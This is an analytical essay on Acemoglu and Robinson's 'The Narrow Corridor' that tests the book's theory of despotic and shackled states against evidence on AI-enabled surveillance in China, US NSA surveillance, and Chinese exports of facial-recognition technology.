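# Acemoglu and Robinson's "The Narrow Corridor" on AI surveillance and despotic states

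## The theory of liberty in "The Narrow Corridor"

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, examines why some countries are free and why, for most of history, most people have not been. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had earlier written *Why Nations Fail* (2012) together. They argue that liberty survives only where a capable state and an organised society hold each other in check. The book opens with three rival forecasts for the world: liberal democracy everywhere, spreading anarchy, or "digital dictatorship", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's term for a regime that uses artificial intelligence to monitor and direct how people act, communicate and think. Acemoglu and Robinson expect no single outcome, and their theory is meant to explain why countries diverge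 and why so few change course afterwards.

### Liberty as the absence of dominance

"The Narrow Corridor" takes its definition of liberty from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. Pettit calls the opposite condition dominance, and it exists even when nobody uses the power. An employee who dares not complain because the employer could retaliate at will lives under dominance, as does a debtor who depends on a lender's goodwill. Such people watch the more powerful person's moods, flatter, and keep quiet.

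Economists would say the punishment in these cases is "off the equilibrium path", meaning that it does not happen, because the threat has already changed what people do. A count of arrests or beatings could therefore be near zero in a place where hardly anyone is free.

The definition is demanding because it covers power from any source. Custom can dominate people as thoroughly as a police force can. Acemoglu and Robinson tell of a Luba man in Central Africa who owed three slaves as compensation for his wife's death, could find only two, and handed over his daughter as the third. Because of such restrictions, which they call the "cage of norms", they deny that people without a state are free.

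### The three Leviathans

Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War, used the name Leviathan for a state strong enough to stop people killing one another. He thought it mattered little whether a monarch or an assembly ran it. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the name to any state and sort states by their strength and by who controls them. An Absent Leviathan is a state too weak to enforce laws or provide services, or no state at all. A Despotic Leviathan can do these things but gives society no say in how its rulers use their power. A Shackled Leviathan is also capable, but an organised society monitors it, contests its decisions and can remove its leaders. "Leviathan" is shorthand throughout for rulers, politicians and officials, and sometimes for the rich people who influence them.

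Acemoglu and Robinson define a despotic government by the fact that nobody outside it can stop it, and they treat repression as a consequence. The opening chapter illustrates despotism with Nazi Germany and with China under the Communist Party, and describes camps and killings at length. A despotic government can send people to camps because it is unchecked, and it would remain despotic if it closed the camps but was still free to reopen them. This matches the book's definition of liberty, under which such power harms people even when it is not used.

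### The diagram

Figure 1 of the book shows the theory on two axes. The horizontal axis measures the power of society, meaning how well ordinary people can act together, through associations, protests, elections or shared customs, and how well they can stop anyone from rising too far above the rest. The vertical axis measures the power of the state, a slightly misleading label because Acemoglu and Robinson include the power of political and economic elites as well as the capacity of state institutions. A country can therefore move up the diagram without any change in its bureaucracy if its richest families or companies gain power.

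Most premodern societies began near the bottom left, with little of either. What happens next depends on who starts out ahead.

In the region of the Despotic Leviathan, the state and its elites are stronger than society, and the country moves up and to the left. Rulers use their advantage to break up whatever might oppose them, which makes further opposition easier to break up.

Where society is stronger than the state, the state weakens until it almost disappears. The Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state when the British colonised them, distrusted anyone who gained power and used accusations of witchcraft to bring them down. In 1939 they accused the chiefs the British had appointed. Customs like these keep the Leviathan absent and leave the cage of norms intact.

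The corridor lies between the two regions, where state and society are close enough in strength for liberty to grow. The arrow in the corridor points up and to the right, which means both sides gain strength. The book's least expected claim is that a state that has to answer to its citizens ends up more capable than one that does not, so this arrow also ends higher than the despotic one.

The corridor does not reach the bottom left corner, where state and society are both weak, because a shackled state becomes possible only after both have built some basic capabilities. The Tiv, for example, could stop a chief from emerging but could not control one who had already established himself. Belief in witchcraft would fade once a ruler won respect, and a people organised by kinship had no forum in which to oversee him. The most likely ruler was one clan dominating the others, so the Tiv had to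 choose between despotism and no state.

### The race between state and society

A country stays in the corridor only through continual effort by both state and society. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run hard just to stay in place. Officials and politicians tend to want more power, and a complicated society needs them to have some of it. As their power grows, citizens have to become better organised at the same pace.

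Athens is the book's model case. Solon, the city's chief magistrate in 594 BCE, cancelled the contracts under which debtors pledged themselves as collateral, let anyone bring a lawsuit, and made public officials responsible for enforcing the law. Cleisthenes, whom a popular uprising brought to power in 508 BCE, built up taxation and public services and opened the governing council to all male citizens over thirty. He also let the assembly vote to banish anyone who had become too powerful for ten years. The state grew at each step because people who trust that they can control officials will let those officials do more. The process was not smooth, since a series of tyrants ruled in the years between the two reformers, and it can fail completely when each side tries to destroy the other.

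This is also why Acemoglu and Robinson put little faith in constitutions alone. The drafters of the United States Constitution in 1787 left out most of the rights it later became famous for. Several state conventions refused to ratify it without them, and James Madison gave way. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu said that liberty originates in people mobilising to defend it, not in "clever institutional design". In the book, constitutions are still useful because each person is tempted to leave organising to others, and regular elections and assemblies make that problem easier to solve than sporadic revolt does.

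Outside the corridor the feedback runs the other way, which makes the theory path-dependent, in that a country's options depend on its history. Acemoglu said in the same interview that the longer a despotic state lasts, "the more self-reinforcing it becomes". On this reasoning, growing richer does not by itself bring a country closer to the corridor. New coalitions can still change the country's direction, but they start from a worse position each year.

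Technology can also shift the balance. Bronze weapons were expensive, so the elite in Bronze Age Greece had a natural monopoly on them. By the eighth century BCE cheap iron had replaced bronze, and ordinary farmers could arm themselves as hoplites, the heavy infantry of the Greek cities. They could fight foreign armies and also their own aristocrats. On the diagram, Athens moved to the right. The example is brief and supports only a limited conclusion. Iron was available well beyond Athens, and in the book's own account it took Solon, Cleisthenes and their successors to turn the farmers' new strength into lasting institutions.

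### The formal model

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) also put the argument in mathematical form in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, a paper in the *American Political Science Review*. They treat politics as a repeated contest between an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. ("Inclusive" is the paper's word for shackled.) The state's capacity is *s* and society's is *x*, each between 0 and 1. The elite invest in things such as a tax system, while citizens invest in their ability to organise. Both capacities decay at a steady rate, so each side must keep investing to maintain its own. Investment also costs more for a side whose capacity is below a certain threshold because, they reason, the first tax office or the first national association is the hardest to build.

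The two sides contest the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite win if

*s* ≥ *x* + σ

where σ is a random number, centred on zero, that stands for luck. The value of a little extra capacity then depends only on the gap between the sides, and it is greatest when they are level. In a close contest a small addition often decides the result. In a lopsided one it almost never does, so the weaker side gives up investing, and the stronger side, with nobody to keep ahead of, slackens too.

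The paper's simulation gives the numbers for a worked path. An investment of *i* costs 3.25*i*², decay is 0.1 per unit of time, and the threshold is 0.35. The value of extra capacity, *h*, is ½(1 + cos π(*s* − *x*)), which falls from 1 when the sides are level to 0 when the gap is 1. The income at stake is 1, as in the paper's main assumption. Each side invests until the cost of a further unit, 6.5*i*, equals its value. Above the threshold, *i* is therefore *h*/6.5, and a side holds steady when *h* is 0.65, because investment then equals decay.

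If the state starts at 0.6 and society at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and *h* is about 0.98, so each side invests 0.15, loses 0.10 to decay, and gains 0.05 per unit of time. After eight units, the state reaches its ceiling of 1 and society is at 0.9. Society reaches 1 soon afterwards.

Now keep the state at 0.6 but start society at 0.1. The gap is 0.5 and *h* drops to 0.5. The elite invest only 0.077, less than they lose to decay. Society pays the surcharge for being below the threshold (0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25), invests 0.038, and shrinks by 0.062 per unit of time. Its capacity is gone within about one and a half units. The state declines as well, until it settles near 0.40, where *h* is back at 0.65. At that point the elite win about 85 per cent of contests, with less than half the capacity of the evenly matched state. Swap the two starting values and society ends at 0.40 with no state at all. (The paper's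 footnote gives the income at stake as 0.6. With that figure even level sides would shrink, since 0.6 is less than the 0.65 they need.)

These are the three regions of Figure 1, and they arise here without any difference in geography, culture or wealth. The result depends on how much the players value the future, which the players above ignore. If they look ahead but discount the future heavily, all three outcomes survive. If they are patient enough, the despotic and weak states disappear and every country ends in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption of impatience by arguing that ruling families die out and wars destroy states. That seems a fair description of early modern princes, but it is less obviously true of a ruling party that plans for decades.

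A shock that strengthens the state can move a country with a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced country out of it. "The Narrow Corridor" uses war as an example. The Habsburg threat drove the Swiss cantons to unite, while the Thirty Years War set Prussia's rulers on the way to overriding the assemblies that voted their taxes. In Montenegro, constant fighting with the Ottomans was not enough to make the clans accept a central government. By this logic, the effect of a new instrument of state power on liberty depends on where the country starts relative to the corridor.

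The historical evidence that shackled states grow more capable is weaker than the theoretical argument. Prussia collected about 5 per cent of national income in tax in 1860, and the authors put Switzerland at about 10 per cent. But the recorded figure for the Swiss central government is only 1.8 per cent. The authors found no estimates of cantonal taxes from the period, so they estimated them from the ratio between local and federal taxes since 1965.

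### What two variables leave out

The model describes a country with only two numbers, so it leaves out conflicts within society over religion, class and race, as well as conflicts among elites. Acemoglu and Robinson concede in the book that ignoring these conflicts is "a huge simplification". In an earlier draft of the model, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), they list more specific omissions, such as differences between monarchs and lords and differences of income and identity among citizens. As a partial justification, they say that the simple version already yields new insights and opens the way to richer ones.

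Their other defence, in the book, is that the two variables already account for such conflicts, because a divided society counts as a weaker one. Lebanon makes this hard to accept. The book places it with the Tiv, among the cases where society is stronger than the state. Yet it also describes how the Lebanese could not act together when rubbish piled up in Beirut in 2015, because rivals immediately accused the protesters of serving one religious community or another. Lebanon's communities have great power to block the state but very little to steer it, and a single measure of society's strength cannot capture both. The theory also risks being circular if a society's strength can be judged only by whether it succeeded in controlling its state.

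Divisions among elites also matter because they can shape the terms on which a country enters the corridor. The American founders who wanted a strong central government had to bargain with Southern slaveholders who feared one, and as a result the Bill of Rights did not bind the individual states. The diagram gives a whole country one position, but dominance affects some people in a country more than others. In 1930, by the book's count, 44 of the 89 counties along Route 66 contained towns that barred Black people after sunset.

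## What the book says about surveillance in China and the United States

"The Narrow Corridor" begins with predictions by other writers. In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama expected every country to end up with institutions like those of the United States. In 1994 the journalist Robert Kaplan looked at West Africa and predicted anarchy. The third possibility, digital dictatorship, comes from Harari's essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", published in 2018, the year before the book. Acemoglu and Robinson offer one piece of evidence for it, the Chinese state's growing control over "the Internet, the media, and the lives of ordinary Chinese". They add that the recent history of the Middle East and Africa makes anarchy just as easy to imagine, and then turn to the Congo.

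Digital dictatorship comes up again only twice in the two chapters that set out the theory. At the end of the first, Acemoglu and Robinson deny that every country will succumb to dictatorship, "whether digital or just of the good old-fashioned sort". In the second, they match each forecast to a path on their diagram. Digital dictatorship becomes one version of the Despotic Leviathan, and different countries can have different futures.

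This addresses digital dictatorship as a forecast for the whole world, but not the causal claim in Harari's title, that technology favours tyranny. If AI strengthened rulers everywhere, countries could still diverge, but fewer would end up free. In the book's theory, a new tool matters only by changing the power of the state or of society, as iron weapons did in Athens. Acemoglu and Robinson do not work out which side AI helps or develop a theory of AI and dictatorship.

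### China's path

The Narrow Corridor uses China as its example of a Despotic Leviathan. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree with the many policymakers and commentators who expected China to become more like a Western democracy as it grew richer and traded more. On their diagram, the arrow for despotic states never bends towards the corridor. Part of their reason, given in Chapter 7, is that a powerful state developed so early in China that it removed popular participation in politics altogether. Acemoglu told MIT News that the country had had "2,500 years of state despotism", and that dreams of a smooth change to democracy were therefore misplaced.

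The other part concerns the steps that rulers today keep taking to weaken society so that it cannot challenge them. Surveillance is one of these steps. People who want to protest must first find one another, and officials who can read their messages can stop them at that stage. On the diagram, this surveillance moves a country to the left as well as upwards.

Growth has so far not produced the change the optimists expected. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, China's output per head rose nearly fiftyfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and personal freedoms "expanded immensely" along with the private economy. Yet the essay finds little sign of the organised counterforce the corridor requires. The book's prediction holds up well here, but its description of China, "naked repression and dominance", leaves out much of what changed in people's lives. Acemoglu and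 Robinson could reply that a freedom the party can withdraw at will is not liberty in Pettit's sense.

More recently, the political scientist Jennifer Lind has argued that "smart authoritarians" combine more inclusive economic policies with low-intensity repression. A reviewer of Lind's book in China Books Review (2026) questions whether this is a new kind of tyranny, and suggests that the party may simply be perfecting its social control with tools ranging from blanket video surveillance to predictive policing.

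Zeng (2020), in *自由与繁荣的国家—社会平衡*, a review from Peking University, calls the book's treatment of China crude and Eurocentric, and complains that the chapter only summarises standard views from Western scholarship. Zeng also thinks it unrealistic to deny that economic development can change how much power Chinese society has. Evidence could settle this last objection, but the review gives no case in which growth has shifted the balance between state and society.

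### Camps and neighbours

The party's system of "re-education through labour" dates from 1955. Deng Xiaoping expanded it after 1979 because he saw it as a useful complement to his economic reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson report that by 2012 there were around 350 camps with 160,000 detainees, and that officials could hold a person for up to four years without any legal process. The important point for their theory is that the camps grew during the same decades as the economy.

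China's legislature abolished this system in December 2013. A few years later, officials in Xinjiang built a new network of camps for Uyghurs and other Muslims. Closing one set of camps did not prevent the next, which supports defining despotism by the lack of a check on rulers.

The book's most direct example of surveillance is the "Fengqiao experience", which involved no technology. In 1963, officials in Fengqiao, a district in Zhejiang province, carried out one of Mao Zedong's political campaigns without arresting anyone. They induced residents to monitor their neighbours, report on them publicly and help to "re-educate" them. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the episode as a prelude to the Cultural Revolution, in which hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, died. It also closely fits their definition of dominance, because everybody had reason to fear their neighbours even though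 nobody went to prison. In October 2013 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, praised the Fengqiao experience and urged officials to follow it.

Human informers still matter in China, even with its many cameras. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that the Chinese Communist Party has held on to power mainly because it can spy on its citizens almost constantly. The Signal (2024) reports that Pei considers facial recognition an important part of the Chinese system, but not the most important one.

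Control of the internet also combines old and new methods. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that soon after Xi took over the party in November 2012, the authorities began improving their tools for monitoring and punishing subversive comments online. They also used new technology to reinforce the "Great Firewall", which controls what information reaches Chinese users.

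### The social credit system

When "The Narrow Corridor" came out, many Western writers saw China's social credit system as the nearest thing to a digital dictatorship. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes it in the usual way, as a nationwide system that would use data from many sources to assess the conduct of every person in the country, and compares it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Anyone who reads the warnings about China in "The Narrow Corridor" with that picture in mind will misunderstand how the system has worked.

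Its harshest penalties for individuals have come from blacklists, the best known of which is for people who do not pay their debts. Groot recounts in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* that in November 2019 the authorities blacklisted Wang Sicong, a billionaire's son, over an unpaid debt. He could no longer fly first class, ride high-speed trains or buy luxuries. Some 23 million people had received similar punishments. In some places, public screens showed debtors' faces when they were nearby, or people around them received a warning on their phones.

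Officials put a person on a blacklist for a particular failure, such as an unpaid debt, and do not need to combine that person's friendships, purchases and opinions into a single score. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis on the system, cites a 2019 news report in which China's planning agency said local governments could use personal credit points to reward people but not to punish them. The scores that cities experimented with were therefore separate from the penalties that alarmed foreign readers.

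Much of the social credit system is not aimed at private citizens. The policy documents that Knight lists include rules from Chongqing for punishing employers who break labour law, central guidelines on honesty in scientific research, and annual reports that evaluate whole cities. A State Council meeting in 2020 dealt with improving the rules on penalties, and a central policy document of 2022 tied social credit to the economic slogan "high-quality development". Early local schemes for residents could also be less imposing than they sounded. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, launched one in March 2010. A month later, Chinese media reported that most people had mixed feelings about it or did not know about it, and it could not have made those who did not know about it more careful.

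The correction weakens social credit as an example of AI watching everyone, but it weakens the book's theory less. A travel ban is a serious power, and public shaming affects people well beyond the debt that prompted it. The book's definition depends on whether someone outside the government can stop officials from extending the lists to other kinds of conduct, and in China nobody reliably can.

### What a despotic state can find out

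The picture of an all-seeing dictatorship also conflicts with the book's own argument that a state nobody controls will learn less about its people than it wants to. The political scientist James Scott called a society "legible" when the state can see, count and identify its people. The simplest tool for this is a census, which tells officials where people live, how educated they are and perhaps what they earn. This information helps the state provide services, collect taxes and, if necessary, coerce people. People have reasons to be counted, since otherwise they may miss out on services and representation, but they will hide if they expect officials to misuse the information.

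Lebanon is the example of a society that refuses to be counted. Its last census, in 1932, found that Christians made up 51 per cent of the population. A 1943 agreement used that result to reserve the presidency for a Maronite Christian and the premiership for a Sunni Muslim, and to give Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. The 1989 peace agreement changed the ratio to equal shares, although nobody knew the real numbers. Some communities could lose their share of power after a new count, and each fears that its rivals might take control of a state that has better information. Lebanon has an Absent Leviathan, however, so the case shows that distrust keeps people out of official records, but not what a despotic state could extract from them by force.

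Acemoglu and Robinson use Chinese schools, which are free by law, as an example of corruption. When Zhao Hua went to enrol her daughter at a Beijing primary school, district officials already had a list of what each family had to pay, and she had to deposit $4,800 at a bank. An elite high school in the city gave pupils an extra point for each $4,800 their parents contributed. A place at the most prestigious schools could cost $130,000 in bribes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that controlling corruption depends on people who trust the state enough to risk reporting it, and that few will do so under a despotic state.

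Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the government had banned the school fees five times since 2005 and so evidently knew about them. It lacked the ability, or perhaps the will, to make its own officials obey. The railways had the same problem. China built 40,000 kilometres of high-speed line in under sixteen years, which The Ideas Letter counts among the country's great achievements. The book mentions the network because of Liu Zhijun, the railway minister arrested in 2011, whose charges included owning 350 apartments and holding over $100 million in cash. A despotic state can evidently be very good at building things even when its leaders fail to control what their subordinates take.

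The evidence on economic statistics fits the argument better. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, described China's GDP figures as "man-made and unreliable" and suggested looking at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending instead. Local officials have a motive to inflate GDP because good figures help their careers.

Li's alternatives also point to a weakness in the argument. An electricity meter records consumption whatever the factory manager thinks of the party, and its readings are harder to falsify than answers to a questionnaire. Phones, payment apps and cameras similarly record where people went and whom they met without asking them anything. Diễn Đàn's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* adds that AI lowers the cost of surveillance. Software can read messages and track movements without wages, so a regime can watch more people with fewer staff. If information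 no longer depends on cooperation, a despotic state no longer has one of the handicaps that Acemoglu and Robinson assign to it.

Acemoglu and Robinson name three sources of bad information in China: businesses that stay unregistered, individuals who keep things from the state, and bureaucrats who manipulate data to get ahead. Automatic records reduce the handicap most where businesses and individuals were hiding information. For example, a street trader who takes payment by phone leaves a record that a cash business didn't. The records help much less with bureaucrats, who still choose which figures to report to their superiors and can still leave out an embarrassing one.

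People's opinions are harder to record than their movements. Diễn Đàn also points out that citizens who assume they are being watched change their behaviour without physical force. This helps a ruler who wants obedience, but it also makes it harder to learn how many people would join a revolt, because citizens have become careful. The legibility argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about beliefs and officials, and has become much weaker as a claim about where people are and what they do.

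### The National Security Agency

The book's clearest case of a government gathering information without people's cooperation is the United States, its main modern example of a Shackled Leviathan. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the American state holds "a huge amount of information about what its citizens are up to", but argue that, "for the most part", it does not use this information to repress people.

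Chapter 10 traces the surveillance to the compromises of 1787, which left the federal government with limited powers. Public suspicion made it hard to expand those powers openly, so officials facing new threats looked for ways around the limits and came up with what the book calls "innovative, sometimes unusual solutions". Much of what they built for national security escaped public control.

The book follows the pattern through the Cold War. In 1974 *The New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had spied on the antiwar movement and other dissidents at home. The Senate's Church Committee found that intelligence agencies had targeted almost every part of American society. Congress responded in 1978 by creating a special court to approve warrants for this kind of surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents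 showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of people who were not under investigation. One secret order required Verizon to hand over its call records every day, including those of local calls. Another programme, PRISM, obtained users' communications from large internet companies.

The Danish government openly arranged for internet data to be kept on a similar scale, including device addresses and connection times. According to the book, Danes accepted this because they trusted their government not to use the records to snoop on them or imprison them for their political views. Americans did not have that trust in their government, so officials acted in secret. When the public found out, it had more reason for distrust, which makes an open programme harder to propose in future.

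Under the alternative, which Acemoglu and Robinson call "trust and verify", citizens let the state take on a new power while increasing their own ability to monitor and control it. This is the Red Queen effect applied to a single decision. Secrecy prevents this oversight, since nobody can supervise a programme without knowing that it exists.

The idea is a useful standard for judging surveillance laws, but the American case supports the theory less than it first appears to. An agency that can copy a nation's phone records is not weak in any ordinary sense. The book can treat open surveillance in Denmark as a sign of trust and hidden surveillance in America as a sign that society was too strong to permit it. If both outcomes support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. A simpler reading is that American society failed to control the agency for years, and that the 1978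 law reassured people without giving them much control.

The record of the special court supports this reading. Normally only government lawyers appeared before it, and the people under surveillance rarely found out, so they could not appeal. Between 1979 and 2013 the judges refused 12 of 35,333 requests. Lawyers may have withdrawn or improved weak applications first, so that figure alone does not prove that the judges approved requests uncritically. But outsiders had almost no way to check the court's work.

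Consistency also requires holding the United States to the test that the book applies to China. Somebody must be able to stop American officials from using their files to repress people, even if they mostly refrain from doing so. Congress did intervene after Snowden's disclosures. In 2015 it ended the NSA's own bulk collection of phone records and provided for outside advocates to appear before the court, although the agency could still obtain a great deal of data from the phone companies. China's security services have faced no comparable reversal forced by voters, newspapers and an elected legislature. Yet in both 1974 and 2013, the correction in the United States began only when secret information reached the press, and in the second case federal prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage.

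## Whether AI makes a despotic state stronger

AI could strengthen a despotic state by helping its rulers control people, and Acemoglu argued in 2024 that it does. AI could also give the country a source of growth that does not require liberty. The two effects need separate evidence, because a government can be good at watching its citizens while its economy falls behind. Economists have studied both effects mainly in China and mainly through facial recognition.

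### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott, from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.

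They compared prefectures (the level of government below the province) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else could still explain the pattern. A booming city, for example, might have both more protests and more money to spend on software. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. They combined 18 weather measures with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. Thunder can affect whether people go out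 to protest, but it gives a police department no other obvious reason to sign a contract. If purchases follow the unrest that the weather predicts, the unrest probably caused them.

Purchases did follow it, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. That range is probably too high, since the procedure splits the data at random and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24.

It is harder to find out whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how strongly different prefectures reacted to the same kind of weather. Leaving out the controls, their equation is

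unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × AI + *c* × (weather × AI)

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "AI" is all the facial recognition that the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. A negative *c* means that the technology weakens the effect of weather on unrest. Measured in standard deviations, *a* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23. Weather that raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of AI raised it by 0.69 in a prefecture with one standard deviation more, or 25% less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no difference.

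Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run cities simply have fewer protests. A history of unrest did not dampen the reaction either.

The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps police contain protests when protest is likely. It is much weaker evidence of how many protests the technology prevents overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is close to zero. The true effect may be larger, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI, but Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate it directly. The estimate of *c* is also imprecise, and in their simplest version it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

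The data also have gaps. News reports miss some events in a censored country, although their totals were close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. The main analysis omits contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially intense. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability.

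Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. If this continues, rulers will depend on fewer people who could refuse an order. Facial recognition, like the monitoring of private messages, moves a country up and to the left on the book's diagram, toward a stronger state and a weaker society.

### Growth without liberty

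Acemoglu and Robinson argue in the book that innovation needs creativity and creativity needs liberty. In their view, a despotic state can grow for decades by building infrastructure and copying foreign technology, but its growth runs out when there is little left to copy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes Acemoglu as saying that China "picked the low-hanging fruit from the world technology frontier". In an interview with Prospect, Robinson gave the Soviet Union as a precedent. Its economy grew quickly for 40 or 50 years, mostly by accumulating capital, with much less innovation.

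Bequelin (2026) points out in *The Perfect Dictatorship?* that Acemoglu and Robinson call innovation "much harder" under a Despotic Leviathan, not impossible. One successful industry therefore cannot refute their claim, though it can show that the obstacle is smaller than they suggest.

Facial recognition is such an industry, and surveillance helped it grow. The software learns from video of faces taken from many angles, and the police have more of this video than anyone. A firm that works for them can train on it and may then use what it has learned in a product for shops. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared firms whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of data with firms whose contracts gave them little, measuring access by the number of advanced cameras the local police had. The firms with more data later developed more commercial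 software. Beraja, in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, put the difference at about two products over three years.

*AI-tocracy* adds that contracts signed for political reasons are just as effective at raising firms' software output. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and about half of these were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and competitors without contracts did not seem to lose out.

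Security contracts from places with unrest also increased the number of products firms made by more than other government contracts from the same places did. But in one version of the estimate that accounts for firm and contract size, the advantage falls to about four products and could be due to chance.

A count of registered software is a weak measure of originality. Beraja and colleagues describe most of these products as "micro-inventions", and they could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, reports Beraja's view that the study does not contradict earlier research linking democracy to faster growth. But the study does show that state spending on repression can fund innovation in at least one advanced industry, which the book's argument gives little reason to expect.

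That industry may be a special case. Yang, one of the economists behind *AI-tocracy*, starts from the problem in the working paper *China* (2024) that an autocrat cannot credibly promise not to seize a successful company, so entrepreneurs invest less. Facial-recognition firms have some protection because the government needs their products to stay in power. Other companies are more exposed, and since 2019 sudden regulation has hit digital payments, gaming, private tutoring and ride-sharing.

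Yang calls the system under Mao, which relied on fear, "Autocracy 1.0", and the system China developed after the 1970s, which relies on economic opportunity to win support, "Autocracy 2.0". He thinks China may now be going back to the first. Growth has slowed, and Chinese people surveyed in 2023 were substantially less likely to say that effort is rewarded than those surveyed from 2004 to 2014. Better technology also makes coercion more tempting because it takes fewer resources. If Yang is right, AI could help the party keep control while the economy suffers from the weaknesses that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

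Political control can also damage research directly. In *China's Economy Is Rotting from the Head* (November 2022), Acemoglu wrote that many Chinese academics were choosing topics to please their deans and heads of department, and that the quality of their work was suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2024) weigh this kind of harm against the benefit of surveillance data. They expect China to lead in AI if progress depends mostly on large datasets, and the United States to stay ahead if it depends on new ideas. In the 2020 figures they use, China published more AI research than any other country but had only about as many papers in the best journals as Germany or Britain.

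Events since then have favoured China more than the book would suggest. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that, according to The Ideas Letter, reportedly performed about as well as the leading American systems and cost much less to train. DeepSeek built it despite American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

DeepSeek does not fit the account in *AI-tocracy* either, since police video is of little use for training a language model. Censorship should be a handicap, because Chinese social media contain little text on sensitive subjects. Yang notes that Chinese-language posts on Facebook and X, which Chinese censors do not control, can partly fill the gap. A despotic state can therefore benefit to some extent from free speech in other countries, and the book's argument about creativity may hold better for the world as a whole than for any one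 country.

Jennifer Lind gives a different explanation of China's success. In Bequelin's summary, Lind argues that critics look for great inventions and overlook the "process innovation" at which China excels, such as cheaper production and new uses for existing products. Bequelin adds that Lind sees innovation coming under strain as Xi Jinping puts security first.

Robinson himself has doubts about the theory. In *Economic History in the era of Chinese Economic Growth*, he wrote in August 2024 that China had probably begun to innovate at the frontier in some key technologies. He lists the argument that despotic growth is temporary as one of several that may be correct, but suspects that "we just don't have the right intellectual framework" to explain China. He suggests that a Confucian tradition of self-improvement and respect for merit might produce good government without checks on rulers.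 The essay does not test this idea, and the corruption in China's schools and railways is evidence against it.

The book predicts that despotic growth will end but gives no date, so China's record so far cannot disprove it. AI now appears to contradict the stronger claim that a despotic state cannot reach the technological frontier at all.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Chinese firms also sell surveillance AI to other governments. *AI-tocracy* found that a security contract after local unrest made a firm 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The effect is large, because only about 1 per cent of the firms with such contracts exported.

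Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the study found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

The imports coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. This does not prove the technology caused the decline, since a government that has already decided on a crackdown may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. But the imports suggest that a weak democracy near the edge of the corridor can now buy, within a few years, some of the capacity that China's rulers took decades to build, a possibility the book hardly considers.

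### Finding opponents in a large population

The book's legibility argument is about the despotic state's ignorance of its people, which Yang describes as a trade-off between control and information. Under Mao, people were too frightened to complain and local officials exaggerated their successes, which contributed to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Later leaders tolerated some online criticism and small protests, partly to learn where people were unhappy.

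Yang argues that technology has since eased the trade-off. WeChat, China's main messaging service, can remove a message on its servers before the recipient sees it and without the sender knowing. Senders who do not know what triggered the censorship have less reason to become careful. The government stops the message from spreading and can still learn what the sender thinks.

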